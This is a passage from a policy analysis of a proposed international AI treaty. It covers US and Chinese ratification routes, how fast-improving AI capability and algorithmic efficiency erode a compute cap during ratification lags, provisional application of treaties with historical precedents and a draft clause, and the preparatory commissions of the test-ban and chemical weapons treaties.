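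A simple model shows the delay this last point can cause. Suppose each government has an even chance of ratifying within twelve months, its monthly chance stays constant until it ratifies, and governments act independently. If a treaty needs ratification by one particular government, the median wait is twelve months. If it needs two, the median rises to about 21 months, and if it needs six, to about 38. Rivals that coordinate their approval, as the United States and China did over the Paris Agreement, can shorten the wait.

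### American and Chinese approval

The United States has three main ways to accept an international agreement. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 vote. Congress can also approve an agreement by statute, which takes a majority in each house and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Finally, the president can conclude a sole executive agreement on his own authority, and it can take effect on signature.

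Congress has approved an arms control agreement by statute before. Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union on 26 May 1972, and both entered into force on 3 October, a little over four months later. Both houses approved the interim agreement on missile launchers by joint resolution, while the treaty limiting missile defences went to the Senate alone. The choice of route therefore made no difference to the timing when political support was strong.

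A sole executive agreement would suit an incident channel or shared testing by government institutes, but not a cap on private companies. The president cannot create new criminal offences by agreement with a foreign government. A 1961 arms control law also requires a treaty or a statute for any militarily significant limit on American armaments. Whether a military training run counts as an armament is unsettled, but relying on the president alone would invite a challenge.

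China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and end treaties and important agreements. The committee normally meets about every two months. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve less important agreements itself. It approved the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, while the Standing Committee ratified the Paris Agreement on the morning of the day China and the United States jointly deposited their instruments. Under China's 1990 law on treaty procedure, an agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law must go to the Standing Committee, so a binding cap with foreign inspectors would almost certainly need the committee's ratification.

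Formal ratification in China can therefore be quick once the political decision is made. The Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China did not deposit its instrument of ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. The Standing Committee has not ratified the test-ban treaty, which the government submitted to the legislature around 2000. For an AI agreement, the American timetable would probably set the earliest date for entry into force, and the larger uncertainty would be whether China was willing to ratify by then.

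| Route | Who must approve | Best suited to | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Compute cap, inspections | The president, in practice |
| US statute approving an agreement | Both houses of Congress | Compute cap, inspections | The president may leave the agreement, but Congress must repeal the statute |
| US sole executive agreement | The president | Incident channel, shared testing | Any later president |
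| Chinese ratification | Standing Committee | Compute cap, inspections | Standing Committee |
| Chinese approval | State Council | Incident channel, technical exchanges | State Council |

Senate consent is hard to win, but treaties that have it are less durable than that difficulty suggests. President Bush withdrew from the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and President Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Agreements made without congressional approval have been even less durable. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on his own authority in 2016, and the country has since left, rejoined and left again.

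Domestic legislation lasts longer because a president cannot repeal it alone. To implement a cap, Congress would have to make prohibited training runs an offence, create a licensing office for supervised runs, give inspectors lawful access to private data centres, and protect the trade secrets they see there. Scher and colleagues add that moving privately owned chips into monitored facilities might count as taking property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

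The domestic laws that implement a treaty can lag behind the treaty itself. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, about eighteen months after the convention took effect for the United States. An existing statute shortens the gap. The Environmental Protection Agency used its powers under the Clean Air Act to issue rules on ozone-depleting substances in 1988, before the Montreal Protocol took effect. But executive action without a firm statutory basis is easy to reverse. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it fifteen months later.

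The most practical way for the United States to adopt a compute cap may be a single statute that approves the agreement and contains the implementing rules. This would need 60 votes in the Senate rather than the 67 needed for a treaty, and the law would be ready on the agreement's first day. However, the House would also have to agree, and senators who think arms control agreements should be treaties might object. Chinese ministries can write rules quickly. The country's first regulations on generative AI took effect in 2023, about four months after they were released in draft. But rules that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would raise security questions that no legislative procedure can settle.

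### How fast AI is improving

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of growth in AI capability. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019. The estimated pace therefore depends heavily on the starting year.

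The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later put the doubling time at 4.2 months, a slower pace than METR's 89 days. Its estimate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), uses a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Four months is a reasonable central figure, though both estimates rely on METR's measurements and so do not confirm each other independently.

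METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and in May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In March it had corrected its modelling, which cut the values of recent models by up to a fifth. The data therefore cannot show whether the doubling has continued at the same pace since spring.

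Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, which has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise is roughly linear, so the index has no doubling time, but it gives a similar impression. Twenty months at that rate would add about 23 points, almost the gap between GPT-4 (125.8) and GPT-5 (150), two OpenAI models released 29 months apart.

Some observers doubt that test results are as significant as they seem. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads the results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat. A model that completes a two-day programming test may still fail at two days of ordinary work, where instructions are vague and mistakes accumulate. Time horizons are better evidence of rapid change in capability than of how dangerous a particular model is.

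### What happens during a ratification lag

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With a four-month doubling time, it would grow by 2^2.5, or about 6-fold, during New START's ten-month lag between signature and entry into force, and by 2^5, or 32-fold, during the Non-Proliferation Treaty's twenty-month lag. If AI models could handle tasks of two working days when a treaty opened for signature, they could handle tasks of about eleven working days ten months later and 64 working days twenty months later.

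| Ratification lag | Horizons, doubling every 89 days | Horizons, doubling every 4 months | Horizons, doubling every 7 months | Training efficiency, tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months (New START) | 11× | 6× | 2.7× | 2.5× |
| 20 months (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 115× | 32× | 7× | 6× |
| 28 months (high seas treaty) | 760× | 128× | 16× | 13× |

The largest numbers in the table deserve little trust because they extend METR's 89-day rate beyond the roughly two years of data behind it. The seven-month column is a better test of how much the argument depends on speed. Even at that slower rate, the length of task a model can complete grows sevenfold during a lag like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's.

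AI capability also grows during waiting periods that drafters add for convenience. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in 90 days, 2.8 in 180 days, and 64 over a two-year minimum like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments need time to pass laws and can use the waiting period to do so, but a government that had already passed its law would gain nothing from the wait.

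### How a compute cap ages

Scher and colleagues expect a fixed cap to loosen as algorithms improve. They cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after t months a fixed cap of C operations permits a level of capability that would have required C × 3^(t/12) operations when the cap was set.

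If a cap of 10^24 FLOP took effect ten months after it was agreed, it would permit a level of capability that had required 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of agreement. After twenty months the figure would be about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and after 51 months, the Chemical Weapons Convention's lag, roughly 10^26 FLOP. To hold capability at the agreed level despite a twenty-month lag, negotiators would need to lower the cap to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the time it took effect.

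Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below the training compute of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. If training efficiency tripled each year, a new model trained within the cap would match DeepSeek-V3 after twelve months and gpt-oss-120B after about eighteen. If ratification took as long as it did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the cap would, by the time it took effect, allow new models as capable as the ones it was set to exclude.

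The limit on unmonitored chips also weakens as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from inspection, partly because a run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s takes about a week. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take nearly two years, which makes the limit a useful safeguard. After twenty months of better algorithms, the same result would take only about 16 weeks. Newer hardware does not weaken the limit in the same way, because the draft counts faster chips as more H100-equivalents.

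Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. A comparable invention during ratification could make a signed cap obsolete at once. Their draft agreement would restrict the research that leads to such inventions, but only after entry into force.

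Training compute also doesn't measure gains made after training. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, showed that a model can do better when it uses more computation per question. A cap on training compute doesn't limit that extra computation, and no correction to the FLOP number would account for it.

### If progress slows, or a technical body updates the limits

The case for a quick entry into force would survive a moderate slowdown in AI progress. Such a slowdown is possible, since chips, electricity and training data could all become scarcer, and the philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable one from 2027. But if horizons doubled only once a year, they would still grow about threefold in twenty months. If efficiency improved at half its estimated pace, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would by then allow a model that would have needed 2.5 × 10^24 at signature. Only a near halt would make a two-year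 lag harmless, and drafters have no good reason to count on one.

AI capability could also grow faster than these figures suggest. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems may come to automate AI research, which would speed up the development of later systems. A treaty written for the average trend would then fall behind sooner.

A more practical reply is that a technical body can revise the limits after the treaty starts. Miotti writes in his draft that the thresholds are imperfect proxies and that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and he has the future agency adjust them. Under the MIRI draft, however, an emergency cut expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it by consensus. If the cap is already too loose when it takes effect, either the United States or China can keep it that way by withholding approval.

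Revisions also have to take effect in domestic law. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, in *NRDC v. EPA*, that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol made after the United States ratified it were not enforceable in American courts. The judges were concerned that enforcing them would let an international body make American law. A new FLOP limit could be unenforceable for the same reason unless the implementing statute required an American regulator to adopt it. Senators may also hesitate to approve a cap that foreign officials can tighten.

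Drafters can avoid much of this with a formula. The text could set the cap at 10^24 FLOP on the day of signature and divide it by three every year unless the parties agree otherwise. Legislators would know exactly what they were approving, and the cap would keep tightening while states ratified. The formula needs no staff or vote, which matters most at the start.

The rate could be wrong. If efficiency improved only twofold a year, a cap falling threefold a year would be about half its intended size after twenty months, and it would block some training that governments had meant to allow. If efficiency improved more than threefold a year, the cap would loosen, though less than a fixed cap would. After a little over four years, the formula would lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP, which the MIRI draft now treats as small enough to need no monitoring, so the agreement would need a deadline for the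 parties to review the rate. A cap that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too loose, because the parties can allow more training later but cannot undo the training of a dangerous model.

### Which provisions age fastest

Some parts of an AI treaty don't have this problem. The table shows how a twenty-month lag would affect the main provisions, using the threefold efficiency estimate and the earlier estimate that world AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year.

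| Provision | What changes | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap | Algorithms and data improve | Permits what took about six times as much compute |
| Limit on unmonitored clusters | Algorithms and data improve | A given result takes about a sixth of the time |
| Register of existing chips | World stock grows about sevenfold | About 86 per cent of chips are new |
| List of approved training methods | Researchers invent new methods | Incomplete, but a technical body can extend it |
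| Definition of a reportable incident | AI agents act in new ways | Needs examples added, though the duty still works |
| Rights of inspection, dispute procedure, withdrawal terms | Little | Nearly unchanged |

An outdated chip register does the least harm, because suppliers' records are easier to obtain for new chips than for old ones, and the MIRI draft would have parties update the register every 90 days. An outdated FLOP threshold is worse, since the treaty would forbid the wrong thing and give the parties a false sense of safety. The draft schedules review conferences every three years but concedes that the interval may need to be shorter.

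Older treaties separate lasting provisions from details that may need to change. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, and they negotiated the details of nuclear inspections in separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. An AI treaty could likewise put inspection rights, institutions and the formula for the cap in its main articles, which legislatures approve once, and leave chip lists and approved methods to annexes that the technical body revises. Legislatures would then ratify the provisions least likely to be out of date by the time they finish.

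## Can an AI agreement be applied provisionally before it enters into force?

Governments can agree to apply a treaty, or parts of it, provisionally while ratification is still under way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty months to go from signature to entry into force, and provisional application could shorten that gap for a compute cap. But a government that applies an agreement early can use only the legal powers it already has, and it can usually stop at short notice.

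### How Article 25 works

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states apply a treaty or part of it provisionally if the text provides for this or if the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains the article in twelve guidelines in its non-binding *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). The UN General Assembly (2021) took note of the guide and encouraged states to circulate it.

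Suppose Arden and Belmar want the treaty's article on incident reports to apply from the day they sign. They could write this into the treaty or conclude a separate agreement, which can be as short as an exchange of letters. The conference that adopts the treaty could also provide for this in a resolution. The Paris Agreement has no clause on provisional application, but according to the United Nations, the decision adopting it recognised that parties could apply it provisionally. One state can also declare that it will apply the treaty provisionally, if the others accept. The Commission says they must accept expressly, and that failing to object is not enough.

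Provisional application creates a binding duty unless the states agree otherwise. If Arden hid an incident while applying the treaty provisionally, it would be breaking international law. But because Arden would not have ratified, its commitment would not count towards the twenty ratifications needed for entry into force unless the treaty allowed it. Some commodity agreements count such commitments, at least for a provisional start. The 1992 sugar agreement could start provisionally once governments with 60 per cent of the votes had either ratified it or promised to apply it.

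A state can end provisional application much more easily than it can withdraw from a treaty in force, by telling the other states that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission considered adding a notice period, like the twelve months that Article 56 of the Vienna Convention requires for withdrawal from certain treaties, but decided against it. A state can also stop applying the treaty only towards a state that has seriously breached it, and resume once that state has remedied the breach. Rights and duties that arose before provisional application ended generally survive.

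A state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own law. It can escape its consent only if it gave that consent in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may agree to such things. But states may agree beforehand on limits that come from domestic law, and many do. The United Nations' *Information concerning the practice of States in relation to the provisional application* shows how much their positions differ:

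- The United States checks whether it can carry out a provision under existing law before agreeing to apply it.
- Canada waits until any legislation it needs is in force.
- Australia generally refuses, but may offer a non-binding political promise instead.
- Brazil entered a reservation to Article 25, because its congress must approve binding treaties.

So if forty states signed a cap, not all of them would apply it from the first day. China's approach is harder to predict. The United Nations' *Materials on the Provisional Application of Treaties* (2023) has 48 entries on state practice, and none covers China.

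### What a signature alone requires

If signatories do not agree to provisional application, their only duty is the one in Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Arden would not have to report an incident, declare a data centre or let in an inspector.

The duty is also hard to enforce because few acts clearly defeat a treaty. Lawyers' standard examples involve destroying what the treaty is about, such as a signatory wrecking a port it has promised to hand over. If an AI treaty exists to prevent superintelligence, a training run that produced it would plainly defeat the treaty. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed a cap of 10^24, but if dozens of larger models already existed, other signatories would struggle to show that the run had made the treaty pointless.

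States take seriously the duty not to undermine a treaty before it enters into force. After the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, the Clinton administration maintained that its signature still bound it by this duty. In June 2002, the day after the United States left the missile-defence treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the duty for START II. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, quotes an explanation that this period matters in arms control because signatories may have made important concessions and because they watch each other closely while deciding whether to ratify.

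It is less clear whether a state that stops applying a treaty provisionally also escapes Article 18. In *Russian Federation*, a United Nations compilation of Russian statements, Russia describes giving notice that it would not become a party to a multilateral treaty. The depositary accepted that provisional application had ended but considered Russia still bound by its signature, and Russia disagreed. An AI treaty could include a sentence stating whether Article 18 still applies after a state ends provisional application.

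Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, notes that people who want a larger role for international law often also want to restrict presidents, yet giving legal weight to unratified treaties lets presidents do more alone. This tension applies even more strongly to provisional application.

### What happened when states started early

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade is the longest-running example of provisional application. Governments negotiated it in 1947, and it was to enter into force once states with 85 per cent of the negotiating group's trade had accepted it. The United States and seven other governments began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948, under a protocol that let any of them leave on sixty days' notice. The agreement never definitively entered into force, so governments kept applying it provisionally until the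 World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

The protocol also excused governments from many of the main rules that conflicted with their existing laws. The United States used this exception to keep a law that imposed duties on subsidised imports without requiring proof that they had harmed American producers. It did not fully adopt that requirement until 1979. An AI treaty with a similar exception would reward governments for passing conflicting laws just before signing.

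The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. A separate protocol applied some provisions from signature for an initial twelve months, including those on the committee that handled disputes. The signatories also exchanged figures on their forces. Western governments soon objected that the Soviet Union had classed several army units as naval forces to keep their weapons outside the limits. The two sides settled the dispute in June 1991, five months before the US Senate approved the treaty. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successors and the other signatories applied the whole treaty provisionally from July 1992, and it entered into force that November. The early exchange of data exposed a disagreement while governments could still refuse to ratify, which is a strong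 argument for starting an AI treaty with declarations.

New START shows that provisional application can cover only a small part of a treaty. Under Part Eight of its Protocol, published by the US Department of Defense, "certain provisions" applied provisionally from signature in April 2010. The warhead limits and inspections did not apply until the treaty entered into force. The previous treaty had expired in December 2009 and the first new inspections took place in April 2011, so neither side had inspectors at the other's missile bases for about sixteen months.

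Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in 2013, although the convention has no clause that allows this. After a sarin attack near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention on 14 September and declared that it would apply it at once instead of waiting the usual thirty days. The International Law Commission cites the case because nobody objected, although its own guideline asks for express acceptance. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, about two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria, and within a year Syria had given up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Provisional application let the inspections start sooner, but it did not ensure that Syria's declaration was complete. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017.

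### How Russia disputed what it had accepted

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in energy. Signatories agreed in Article 45 to apply it provisionally to the extent that doing so was "not inconsistent" with their constitutions, laws or regulations. Russia signed the treaty but never ratified it. After the Russian authorities made huge tax claims against the oil company Yukos and broke it up, its majority shareholders took Russia to arbitration in 2005.

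Russia replied that its law did not let it submit such a dispute to foreign arbitrators without parliament's approval, and that the arbitration clause had therefore never applied. The two sides read the exception in Article 45 differently. If the exception depends on whether Russian law permits provisional application in general, Russia was bound by the whole treaty. If it applies clause by clause, Russia was not bound by the clauses that its law did not support.

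The arbitrators took the first view in November 2009 and in 2014 ordered Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars. A Dutch court took the second view in 2016 and set the awards aside. An appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's final appeal in October 2025, after two decades of dispute over what Russia had accepted. Russia had given notice in August 2009 that it would not become a party, but Article 45 protected investments made before its exit for another twenty years.

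An AI treaty would probably have no court that private claimants could use, so a similar dispute might never be resolved. If Corvia accepted inspections "to the extent consistent with its laws", it could announce when inspectors arrived that its secrecy law kept them out. It would be safer for each state to list in advance the provisions its law prevents it from applying.

### Which AI clauses could start at once

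A government can apply a duty provisionally at once if the duty falls on its own officials. If it falls on companies, the government needs an existing or new law that compels them to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that provisions of a treaty which are not self-executing, and so need legislation to take effect domestically, bind the United States internationally but create no duties that its courts can enforce. A president who agreed to duties for companies without such a law could therefore put the country in breach if a company refused to comply.

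Incident reporting is the easiest part of an agreement to begin early. A 1986 convention on notifying other states of nuclear accidents, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, allowed provisional application, though it needed only three states to enter into force and did so a month later. American and Chinese officials could exchange warnings about incidents they already know of, but making companies report is a separate matter. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, and a 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Neither rule makes companies report to a foreign government. American officials also risk prosecution under the federal Trade Secrets Act if they disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, so even a warning to Beijing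 might need the company's consent.

Each government could declare its own large data centres immediately. It could add private ones from planning records and satellite images, since a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. Chip counts inside private buildings are harder to get. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration used emergency powers to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. The industry sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to destroy the data it had collected. A lawsuit could also stop an emergency survey of data centres.

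Governments depend almost entirely on companies for notice of training runs. The European Union already has the necessary law, which requires developers to tell the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches, or is going to reach, 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Trump revoked a reporting order that relied on a 1950 law about defence production, and a new order would need a statute that could survive a legal challenge. China requires developers to register many public AI services before release, so the government learns about finished products but not about training that has yet to start.

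A freeze on the largest training runs is the hardest measure to apply provisionally. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and a president who ordered private laboratories to stop training would face much the same objection. The US government could stop runs in its own laboratories, but the 1961 arms control law might prevent even that for military systems. China's leaders can put heavy informal pressure on companies, but a formal ban would need a legal basis, since Chinese ministries may not add to companies' duties without a law or a State Council regulation. A provisional freeze would also pre-empt the Standing Committee's decision on ratification.

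Chip registers could begin with exports. The American government already holds licence records for advanced chips that go to restricted destinations, and it could ask manufacturers for sales data. Until Congress acted, it could not compel reports from companies that refused or from chip owners inside the United States. China could order its chipmakers to report, though it might be slower to register chips that reached it illegally.

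Inspections could start only where the host invites them. Governments could open a public supercomputer to each other's experts for a trial visit, and a company could volunteer. The Fourth Amendment generally protects American businesses from forced searches without a warrant, and the Supreme Court applied this to routine workplace safety inspections in 1978. Congress could set up a warrant procedure by statute, as it did for chemical inspections, but an executive order probably could not. China's laws on state secrets and data security would restrict what foreign inspectors could see or take away.

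| Clause | Possible before ratification? | What a state cannot recover if its rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes, for what officials already know | Knowledge of weaknesses it has disclosed |
| Data centre declarations | Yes for government sites; partly for private ones | The locations of its sites |
| Notice of training runs | Yes in the EU; probably needs a new statute in the US | Its recent development plans |
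| Freeze on the largest runs | Only once both powers have laws in place | The time it held back |
| Chip registers | Partly, from export and sales records | An estimate of its chip stock |
| Inspections | By invitation only | What inspectors learned about layout and security |

A duty on private firms must also be public. In 2012 a Russian citizen challenged customs charges imposed under a provisionally applied treaty that the government had never officially published. Russia's Constitutional Court upheld provisional application but ordered legislators to provide for publication of such treaties when they affect private rights. Parties to an AI treaty cannot fairly punish a company for crossing a threshold they have kept secret.

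### The case against starting early

Provisional application may remove the pressure to ratify. The United States signed a 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining and applied it provisionally from that November. *U.S. Provisional Application of the 1994 Deep Seabed Agreement* reports that the government planned to send the underlying convention to the Senate that autumn. The Senate has never voted on the convention. The United States took part in the new seabed authority until a time limit in the agreement ended its provisional membership in 1998, and it still has not become a full member.

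However, the signatories of the European arms treaty still ratified it after applying it early. The European Union and the United Kingdom applied their trade agreement provisionally for only four months in 2021 before it entered into force. In both cases, governments wanted something that only the full treaty could secure. An AI agreement could use the same incentive by reserving votes on technical limits, or guaranteed access to chips, for states that have ratified.

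The risk to secrets is greatest at the start, when one state may declare its data centres honestly while the other sends a partial list. Declaring in small simultaneous batches limits the damage. Arms control researchers have also proposed cryptographic escrow, in which each side draws up its full declaration and hands over a short code computed from it. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents. Each side then discloses its declaration piece by piece, and the other checks each piece against the code. Neither can change its list without being detected after seeing the other's, but the method cannot detect a site omitted from the start.

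Allowing withdrawal at short notice matters little for incident reports but could be decisive for a freeze. Suppose Corvia spends six months of a freeze assembling chips and data. If it may leave without notice, it can start its training run on the day it tells Arden. If it must give sixty days' notice, Arden has two months to prepare its own run or persuade Corvia to stay. A year's notice would protect Arden better, but governments that hesitate to ratify would probably not accept being locked in for a year before they do.

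Governments that cannot take on a legal duty can still make a political promise. The United States never ratified the 1979 SALT II agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, but in 1982 President Reagan said the country would not undercut existing strategic arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The policy lasted until 1986. Such a promise needs no legislation, but American companies could ignore it, just as they could ignore a provisional freeze.

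### A possible clause

The following text is illustrative and its article numbers are invented. Article 4 covers incident reports, Article 5 data centre declarations, Article 6 notice of training runs, and Article 7 the compute cap.

> 1. A State may notify the Depositary that it will apply Articles 4, 5 and 6 provisionally. The notification shall list every provision that the State's law does not permit it to apply. The State may not rely on any limit in its law that it has not listed.
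> 2. Provisional application shall begin on the thirtieth day after both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have given this notification.
> 3. A State need not supply information to another State that has not supplied the corresponding information.
> 4. From the date both States named in paragraph 2 have certified that their laws enable them to stop training runs by private developers, each State applying this Article shall prevent any training run larger than the largest completed before signature. This duty shall end when Article 7 begins to apply.
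> 5. A State may end its provisional application on sixty days' notice. If either State named in paragraph 2 gives notice, any other State may end its own application on the same date.
> 6. Provisional application shall end after twelve months, unless the States concerned agree to one extension of up to twelve months.
> 7. States shall keep information received under this Article confidential after provisional application ends.

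Paragraph 1 is meant to prevent a repeat of the Yukos dispute. Paragraph 4 freezes the largest runs at their existing size instead of imposing the treaty's full cap. This would remove the incentive in the MIRI draft for developers to finish enormous runs before the treaty starts. Without inspections, each side would have to rely mainly on intelligence and satellite images to check the freeze. Checking this way is more plausible for record-breaking runs, which need very large sites, than for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

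The drafters would also need to decide how provisional application affects the treaty's other dates. In some British trade agreements, references to the date of entry into force mean, during provisional application, the date provisional application began. If the MIRI draft copied that rule, the 120-day deadline for consolidating chips would start before most parties had passed the necessary laws. It would be better to apply the rule only to the articles being applied provisionally.

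The time limit on provisional application is a compromise. A longer limit would suit slow legislatures, but it would also let governments apply the easy parts of the agreement for years without voting on the cap. Twelve months would have been enough for New START, which took ten months to enter into force, and twenty-four for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took twenty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer than either limit would have allowed.

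## Can a verification body start work before entry into force?

Provisional application brings a state's promises forward, but someone still has to check that the state keeps them, which is hardest on the first day. Under the MIRI draft, chip factories would have to stop work if the technical body had no inspectors ready to monitor them. Negotiators of two earlier treaties dealt with this problem by creating an interim body, usually called a preparatory commission, to hire staff and set up verification while states were still ratifying. The commission for the chemical weapons ban worked for a little over four years before a permanent organisation replaced it, and the commission for the nuclear test ban is still working after thirty years.

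### The test-ban commission

The states that had signed the nuclear test ban treaty set up its preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, by a resolution that no parliament had to ratify. Under CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the commission has the standing of an international organisation and can make agreements in its own name. Every signatory is a member, whether or not it has ratified, and pays a share of the costs based on the United Nations scale. Members try to decide by consensus. If they fail, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority can decide a matter of substance. The commission lasts until the end of the first conference of the parties, which cannot meet until the treaty is in force, so it has no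 fixed end date.

Its main job is to build a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. The treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, others pick up sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 307 of the 337 planned facilities, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). (The commission publishes under the initials of the organisation it is preparing.)

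States that have not ratified, including China and the United States, take part in this work. In 2025 the commission certified a new station in China and re-approved one in the United States after changes to its equipment. The commission is also building its new analysis system on software donated by the United States. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed, are not members.

The commission had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 and a 2025 budget of $139 million, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). It has received about $3.1 billion since 1997 and has devoted about four-fifths of that to verification. By the end of 2025, signatories had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier, and they froze the budget for 2026.

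North Korea's six nuclear tests were the network's most important trial. In 2006, data from 22 stations allowed analysts to narrow the site of the first explosion to 880 square kilometres. In 2017, data from 189 stations narrowed the site of the last one to 109 square kilometres. The last explosion was much larger than the first, so the growth of the network explains only part of the improvement. Because North Korea announced every test, the tests are also better evidence of the network's speed and accuracy than of its ability to detect a test that a government tries to hide.

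The commission cannot visit the site of a suspicious signal, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only after entry into force. The sole purpose of these inspections is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and who might be responsible. Until then the commission can only prepare for them. It has trained about 240 stand-in inspectors and held full-scale field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Even these exercises need a willing host. The commission planned a third in Sri Lanka for 2025, but Sri Lanka withdrew that February, and the commission arranged for Namibia to host it in 2026.

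The commission also cannot change the treaty's list of stations. It can only recommend changes for the first conference of the parties to consider, so a list drawn up in 1996 still governs what it builds.

Governments have kept paying partly because the network has other uses. The commission reached tsunami warning agreements with Cuba and Peru in 2025, and 153 states have people authorised to use its data. An interim AI body would probably also need to offer a service that members value before the treaty enters into force, such as warnings about weaknesses that several developers share.

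### The chemical weapons commission

Signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention founded a Preparatory Commission on 13 January 1993, the day the convention opened for signature. The permanent Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague later took over from it. OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) describes two planned phases of work. In the first, up to 123 staff drafted rules and chose equipment. The second was to begin with the 65th ratification, which also started the convention's 180-day wait before entry into force.

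The two-phase plan spared governments from paying inspectors for years with nothing to inspect. When the 65th country ratified in October 1996, the commission knew that the convention would enter into force the following April. It raised its authorised staff to 229 and began training 148 inspectors in January. By then it had a laboratory and an equipment store, and it bought about 15,000 items in all. The new organisation started inspecting in June, less than eight months after the 65th ratification.

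The preparations were far from complete. In mid-April the commission had filled 175 of its 229 posts, and 97 members together still owed more than a third of the budget for the second phase. The rules were further behind than the staffing. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, counted 23 agreements and guidelines that the commission was supposed to draft, and it settled 10 of them. It had also identified 46 further questions, and the new organisation began with about 60 issues unresolved in all.

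The organisation worked anyway. Feakes and Kenyon found that inspectors and governments easily settled some questions that diplomats had debated for years, and that others turned out not to need an answer. Kenyon had run the commission's staff, so he had reason to judge its record kindly, but the early inspections support his account. Feakes and Kenyon also describe a problem that no preparation could have solved. The United States did not declare its chemical industry for the first three years, and other governments began to argue over how inspectors should choose industrial sites.

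| | Test-ban commission | Chemical weapons commission |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 1996 | January 1993 |
| Members | 187 signatories in 2025 | 162 signatories |
| Main product | 307 certified monitoring facilities | Inspectors, equipment and draft rules |
| Staff | 340 in July 2025 | 175 in April 1997, plus inspector trainees |
| Inspectors | About 240 stand-ins | 148 in training |
| Budget | $139 million for 2025 alone | About 146 million guilders in total |
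| First inspection under the treaty | None | June 1997 |
| Handover | When the parties first meet | May 1997 |

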